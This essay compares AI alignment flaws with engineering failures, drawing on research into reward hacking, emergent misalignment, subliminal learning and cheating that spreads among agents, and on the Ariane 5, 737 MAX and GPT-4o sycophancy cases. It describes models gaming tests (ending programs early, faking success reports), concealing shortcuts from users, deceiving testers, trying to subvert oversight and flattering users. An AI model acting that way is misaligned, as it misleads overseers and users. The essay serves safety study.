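A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay on the same mathematics, explains why an evaluator's errors may depend on the quality of what it evaluates. Smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. An AI that maximised smiles would have a reason to create that world, so its search would lead it to where the error is largest. According to the essay, optimisation can do worse than a random choice only if errors depend on quality, and this can happen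 even when the evaluator is right on average. An independence assumption can therefore fail inside a single reward model, as well as between a system and its backup.

### How capability turns a small flaw into a large one

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the effect of a fixed flaw in a reward model depends on how many answers it scores. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the model writes five answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because the scores rank the ordinary answers correctly. If it writes 100, the strange answer usually appears and is chosen, and the average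 falls to 0.47.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar argument about much more capable systems. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix them. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. In their model, an AI that behaves randomly is safe because it lacks the skill to do much harm.

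Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer who noticed could change the reward to rule this out. However, they argue that there are too many such failures to rule out in advance, and that a safe objective might require millions or billions of terabytes of information about what people want.

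That figure is doubtful. Their main theorem assumes that the AI can't use how good one outcome is to infer anything about another. A second theorem assumes that it can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real models generalise much more widely because they have learned a lot about human preferences from text. The argument is more convincing about the direction of the risk than its size. It also supports METR's view that current models are safe mainly because they are limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an AI by the right amount can make a flawed objective useful, as keeping the best of five answers did in the three-answer example.

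### Six failures in a medical AI

These theorems treat an alignment flaw as an error in the objective, but flaws can arise in other ways. In July 2026, Yoav Hollander, who co-invented a standard method of testing computer chips, sorted them by how much they resemble ordinary bugs. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* sets out his six examples, all involving an imaginary AI that diagnoses and treats patients:

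1. **Reward misspecification:** the AI marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its reward and nobody told it not to.
2. **Goal misgeneralisation:** it is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners otherwise. In training, doctors were present for the severe cases, so it learned to respond to the doctor instead of the severity.
3. **Motivated reasoning:** it prescribes an overpriced treatment because the reward favours it, but sincerely believes its own medical justification.
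4. **Knowing reward-satisfaction:** it knows that cutting corners breaks its rules and does it anyway for a high reward, without hiding it.
5. **Partial hiding:** it cuts corners and conceals this only where it expects someone to check.
6. **Strategic deception:** it has a hidden aim that lasts from one task to the next, recognises tests, and manages what the testers see.

Hollander regards the first five as bug-like because testers can find them by systematically varying the situation, and can often fix them by improving the specification. Testers would look for the misgeneralised goal by testing severe cases with no doctor present, and for partial hiding by trying unusual situations the AI had no reason to prepare for. Such testing stops working if the AI behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so the boundary between partial hiding and strategic deception is not sharp.

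He tentatively classes one real case as partial hiding. Anthropic reported that a model working on a graded coding task found a finished solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its report to the user. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, although a model capable of such deception might also evade the monitoring.

### Easy to fix does not mean harmless

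Engineers may be able to find and repair a bug-like flaw, but it could do serious damage first. Hollander makes this point himself. In his experience, mistakes in the specification are the failures "that actually kill projects and people". He describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had written down that a robot doing nothing could be dangerous. The missing requirement was obvious after the incident, but a car could have hit the wheelchair user before anyone noticed it.

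To decide whether a flaw is tolerable, designers have to ask how much harm it could do before someone notices it and how hard it would be to find and fix. A flaw can be serious in one respect and minor in the other.

| | Little harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to find and fix** | A birthday card arrives a day late | A medical AI marks the symptoms of a heart attack as "resolved" |
| **Hard to find and fix** | A chatbot keeps overusing a favourite phrase | A medical AI hides dangerous treatment from its testers |

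Hollander ranks six failures by how hard they are to expose. His ranking doesn't account for what the system controls. Reward misspecification is the simplest of the six, but in a busy hospital it could kill many patients before anybody updated the specification.

Hollander argues that fixing the bug-like failures may also make strategic deception easier to recognise, because it leaves fewer innocent explanations for odd results. When testers of an ordinary system stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or the tests can no longer find the bugs that remain. With a highly capable AI, a third possibility is that it has adapted to the tests. Hollander also suggests testing saved earlier versions of a model, because deception has to develop gradually and should be easier to catch before it is fully developed. He is much less confident about this part of his proposal, which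 would fail if the ability emerged suddenly between two saved versions.

### Failures that are not accidents

Some critics of the comparison with engineering argue that reliability methods assume that failures are random. A checksum, for example, is a number calculated from a file to detect accidental changes, but it doesn't protect against someone who alters the file and recalculates the checksum. Storing data on several disks works because they rarely fail together, and voting works because most of the voters are honest. These critics see alignment as closer to computer security, where the designer has an opponent.

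This description of engineering goes too far. Aviation regulators make manufacturers look for shared causes of failure, and the standards treat software faults as systematic. Reward misspecification and misgeneralised goals are also systematic faults, so those methods still apply to them. But engineers use common-mode analysis to find conditions that might happen to defeat several safeguards, and they do not normally assume that the system is looking for those conditions.

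The product rule could understate the risk from such a system even if the safeguards' accidental misses were independent. If a model had a harmful goal and could work out which actions every safeguard would miss, it could choose one of those actions every time.

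## Experiments on whether an alignment flaw spreads

A model would need a harmful aim to look for gaps in every safeguard, and no sensible developer would train one into it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether such an aim can develop from a much narrower flaw. An ordinary bug in a leap-year routine can give other parts of a program the wrong date, but it doesn't weaken the program's password security. Alignment flaws sometimes spread more widely. In experiments, they have affected unrelated behaviour in the same model, other models trained on its output, and agents that only read its work, although many of these experiments used training that no company would choose.

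### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on other subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people then asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

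The experiment had two controls. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the answers were as insecure as before, but users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The control in which the insecure code was requested for a class is the more informative one, because that model learned to write the same bad code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the models differed because of what the answers implied about the assistant. An assistant that slips a security hole into a customer's program is probably malicious, but one that supplies it as a class example need not be. If they are right, the flaw that spread was more general than a habit of writing insecure code.

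### A "toxic persona" inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that more general flaw. They first showed that the effect was not specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

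The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. This training supplied only a score for each answer, so the model could not have learned its broader misbehaviour by copying another model's text.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
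2. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad answers.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether those improved.

Ten features stood out. One controlled misalignment more strongly than the others, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Some of those characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, including their other habits.

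In what engineers call a common-mode failure, one cause produces many symptoms, and the cause here may extend beyond one model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that models misaligned in separate training runs end up with nearly the same internal change. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights and linked those features to web text about villains, domination and harmful agency. Companies train on much of the same web text, so their models may well share this weakness.

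However, the toxic persona does not control every kind of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that training on different sets of bad answers led to different mixtures of misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did reduce its accuracy.

### Whether one cause allows one repair

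Knight and Leveson had to correct 45 faults in their students' programs one by one. If many symptoms have one cause, a developer might remove them all at once without listing them. Wang and colleagues nearly did this when they fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5%, although it was unrelated to code.

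The repair was less complete on a wider range of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after longer retraining. Although the model retrained on health advice had lost most of its broader misbehaviour, it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light retraining would cure other kinds of misalignment.

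Realignment may also be slower than it seems. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and further risky examples did not undo the change. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only a few set-ups, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it suggests that a model can appear realigned because it has learned a different style of answer.

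More seriously, a remedy can hide the flaw. Dubiński and colleagues applied several remedies to models trained on insecure code, then asked them eight general questions. They asked each question both in its ordinary form and with a detail that resembled the training, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code or a note that the request was for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the training |
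|---|---|---|---|
| Add good examples until 90% of the data is insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Add good examples until 20% is insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Give an innocent reason for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row is Betley's control with the excuse. It showed more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, where the corresponding figure was only 0.3%.

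A diluted flaw like the one in the first two rows doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would miss it. Retraining afterwards worked far better. The remaining rate of bad answers, 0.41% on questions chosen to provoke them, may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it would be less tolerable in an agent whose daily work consists of inputs that resemble the training.

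These percentages are not comparable between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a single rate can hide large differences in which behaviours have changed.

### Models that learn to cheat at coding

Few developers would train a model on thousands of sabotaged programs, but many accidentally reward cheating on coding tasks with weak tests. Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding tasks from its production training. Its researchers told the models about possible cheats, either in the instructions or through invented documents added to earlier training, and rewarded any code that passed the tests.

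*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results. Models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea as the classroom excuse, in a form that developers can add to real training. An inoculated model still cheats, but the misbehaviour mostly doesn't spread.

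Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong and described two cheats, one of which was ending the program before any test ran. Afterwards they put it in invented situations where it could, for example, use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a colleague to gain a larger role. Runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, unlike runs that never learned to. Inoculated runs scored about the same as the runs that never learned to cheat.

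They then tried to prevent the misalignment before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weak tests. The model seemed convinced, as it defended the idea in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. A developer who checked the training by questioning the model would have concluded that it had worked.

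Inoculation during training can still leave a model misaligned when the training instruction reappears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that excused them. When they later asked it general questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the same instruction, and none were under two differently worded instructions.

Other researchers found no broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat habitually. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. But the models' scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi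 had sometimes failed before training. Telling the models that cheating was evil while rewarding them for it made no difference.

Fine-tuning on bad examples did produce emergent misalignment in the two models, so they were not immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. They also suspect that Anthropic's invented documents may have taught its models to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that goes with malice. They note that an earlier open reproduction got consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment. In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues found that models that cheated on real coding tasks passed the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

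The effect may also be weaker than the published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way failed and were never published. Together, the results make it plausible that when a coding agent invents test results, the flaw is confined to coding, but a developer can't safely assume this without testing that particular model.

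### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up traits that have nothing to do with the output it copies, which they called *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure:

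1. Tell the teacher that it loves owls, for example.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and discard any answer that contains something else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control that trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

The copy names owls more often. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student, and that the training data could be computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

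The reproduction confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In a Qwen model, the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favourite politician rose from 0.06% in the control to about 78%. The preference for some animals went down, and a Ministral model hardly changed. Inspecting the data would not have helped, since a simple classifier trained to tell numbers from the panda-preferring model apart from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing.

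Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions any step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The danger would then be limited to models with the same starting weights, and a company could protect itself by buying its coding agent and its reviewer from different suppliers.

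Later work found that this transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but is far stronger when they do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the training data in small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control. When both the weights and the data order differed, 19% did, and the typical size of the effect among those students fell from 35 percentage points to less than one.

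This holds when the student learns from finished sequences of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, related models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the training text mentioned no animals.

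Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) regard the effect as fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights of a Qwen model, the transfer disappeared. Transfer also depended on context. One student chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transfer without LoRA, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

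Nearly all of this evidence concerns favourite animals in small models, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to deceive testers. If serious flaws did spread this way, filtering the training data would be a weak defence, and a reviewer model that had learned from the coding agent's output could inherit the defect it was supposed to catch. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied misaligned teachers and found that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determine its strength, which suggests that a well-behaved teacher could also improve a misaligned student.

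### Cheating among agents that read each other's work

Agents can also influence each other without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

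In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. The table combines results for Luna from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
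| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The product rule for independent events badly underestimates how often both agents would cheat here. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat on about 0.5% of these problems. If the second agent read the first one's work after the system had accepted it, it would cheat in 94% of the cases where the first had cheated. Both would then cheat on about 6.6% of the problems, thirteen times as many.

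Vaid's controls help to separate two ways the record might lead agents to cheat, by showing them how or by implying that cheating is allowed. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. A sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted had a larger effect, even with no cheat to copy. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. Implied permission therefore seems to matter a great deal, although agents also copied many cheats that the record marked as rejected.

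The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated persistently in each network. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

None of this changed the agents' weights. Luna already tended to cheat under certain conditions, and one agent's accepted work created those conditions for the others. The flaw is therefore closer to a systematic fault whose trigger spreads between agents than to a defect that itself spreads. A model without that tendency should be unaffected, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats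 far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a developer can't judge a model's tendency to copy cheats by its supplier.

A trigger in the conversation is easier to remove than a flaw in the weights. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

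The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. The experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work. They also don't show what would happen if a developer trained the next model on the accepted cheats.

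## Three case reports: Ariane 5, the Boeing 737 MAX and GPT-4o

In most of those experiments, the researchers planted a flaw and measured its effects. Designers of real systems have to judge how serious a defect is before anyone knows what it will do. Official inquiries have reconstructed such judgements for an Ariane 5 rocket that exploded and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. OpenAI has published its own account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

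### Ariane 5 and its identical guidance units

The first Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996. Just over 30 seconds later it swerved, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in guidance software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from the Ariane 4.

The rocket measured its movements with two guidance units that had the same hardware and software. The main computer took its data from one and would switch to the other if the first failed.

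Part of the software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 the designers let it run into the flight. That way, if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

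The rocket was lost in six steps:

1. The alignment program calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value grew far larger than it ever had before.
2. The program tried to store this value as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first.
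4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason, which left the main computer with nothing to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

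The developers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep processor use within 80% of capacity. They reasoned that the three values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. The conversion that failed involved one of these three. The reasoning was correct for that value on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the value against Ariane 5's planned path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The developers had in effect classed the error as impossible, so they did not have to consider how severe it would be.

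The shutdown rule rested on a different judgement, that a unit would fail because of a random hardware fault and the other unit would probably be healthy. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". The rocket's telemetry could send fault details from only one guidance unit, whichever failed first. For a fault in software that both units ran, the beta factor was 1, and the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. The board thought the shutdown, more than the error itself, doomed the flight. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that engineers assume software is faulty until they can show that it is correct.

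Backup software written by a separate team might have avoided the faulty conversion. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which omitted Ariane 5's flight path and included the shutdown rule.

A realistic test would have caught the problem. Engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models of them instead, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

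### How Boeing rated a fault in MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

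In 2012, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It rated this failure Major in normal flight, two classes below Catastrophic on the aviation scale. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, sets out the assumptions behind the rating:

- Pilots would easily notice the movement.
- They could counter it by pulling on the control column, without unusual skill or strength.
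- They would promptly use the switches to remove the remaining force on the column.
- If the movement continued, they would follow a procedure they had memorised and cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

These assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds. Boeing tested the failure on pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The US NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, points out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that this left out the distractions a false angle reading would cause. The control column would also shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and pilots would get warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

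Because of the Major rating, Boeing did not have to do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or draw a fault tree for this failure. KNKT believes an FMEA could have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

The Major rating also made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing recorded 25 stall warnings on 737s, most of them caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one in ten million hours. Since MCAS used only one of the two sensors, it would receive a false reading perhaps once in 20 million hours. This rate is 200 times lower than the limit for a Major failure but 50 times higher than the limit for a Catastrophic one. Under a Catastrophic rating, relying on one sensor would also have broken the FAA's rule on single failures.

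### How MCAS gained more authority

Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two activations without correction were enough to move it to its limit.

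Boeing reviewed the rating and kept it at Major, reasoning that a fault was more dangerous at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of how Boeing tested the new limit. In one passage it reports that pilots tried the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees in a simulator and rated it Minor, but in its findings it states that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

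Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the MCAS on a US Air Force refuelling tanker, which used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled this feature on the MAX while MCAS was active.

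Few people at the FAA understood the change. Insurance Journal (2020) reported, from an investigation by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, that the agency's flight-test staff knew about it but that Boeing had not pointed it out to the certification engineers. The FAA soon let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the official who approved this told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change. But Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times. A later Inspector General's report, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes and that Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

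### Two crashes and the same faulty assumption

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Bali. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, MCAS activated twelve times before the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, nearly four minutes after the trouble began. They landed safely. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the shaking control column or the use of the cut-off switches.

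Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. At the first activation, the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, as Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the switches until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. He kept the aircraft under control for several minutes, then handed over to the first officer, who corrected the movements less fully. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

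On 10 March 2019, the reading from a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. This crew did cut power to the motor, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that somebody later switched the power back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

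Boeing had in effect counted on the pilots as the backup for MCAS. But the false reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that made it hard for the pilots to work out what was wrong. The crashes were therefore common-mode failures, because the same fault affected both MCAS and the pilots. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alarms at once could affect pilots' responses.

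Suppose pilots who face only an unexpected stabiliser movement fail to recover once in a hundred times. If a false reading reaches MCAS once in 20 million hours, the product rule gives one crash in two billion hours, which is rarer than the limit for catastrophic failures. But two of the three flights that the NTSB examined crashed, and at that rate there would be one crash in 30 million hours. Three flights are too few for a reliable estimate, and even 30 million hours looks optimistic, since KNKT estimated that the whole MAX fleet had flown only about 500,000 hours before the first crash.

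KNKT concluded that MCAS was not a fail-safe design. It found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's authority over the stabiliser as safety issues. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. It also argued that the rules needed repair because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

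The software fix was fairly simple. Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter with the control column. These are much the same safeguards as on the tanker.

Regulators could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, which killed 189 people, but the FAA ordered additions to the flight manual, assessed the risk in December 2018 and let the aircraft keep flying. The defect, already misclassified before the crash, was therefore misclassified again. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that an expert panel later called for substantial changes to how the agency makes such assessments.

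### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This behaviour, called *sycophancy*, is an alignment flaw because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it.

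OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

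The update then went through four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results.
- **Safety tests**, which could stop a launch, mostly asked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
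- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified flattery as the problem.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and so no severity rating for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company treated sycophancy as a matter of personality rather than a problem that could stop a release. It did test for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result would not usually block a launch. After good results from the trial, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

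The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the training. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce more of it, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. The same problem arises when a model judge shares the errors of the model it evaluates. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's guidelines as well as by their own impressions.

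### Recalling a model

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

The update had meanwhile reached many of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If it seriously harmed one user in a million, it could have harmed up to 500 people. A trial with 100,000 users would have had only about a 10% chance of including even one of them, and that person might well have pressed thumbs-up.

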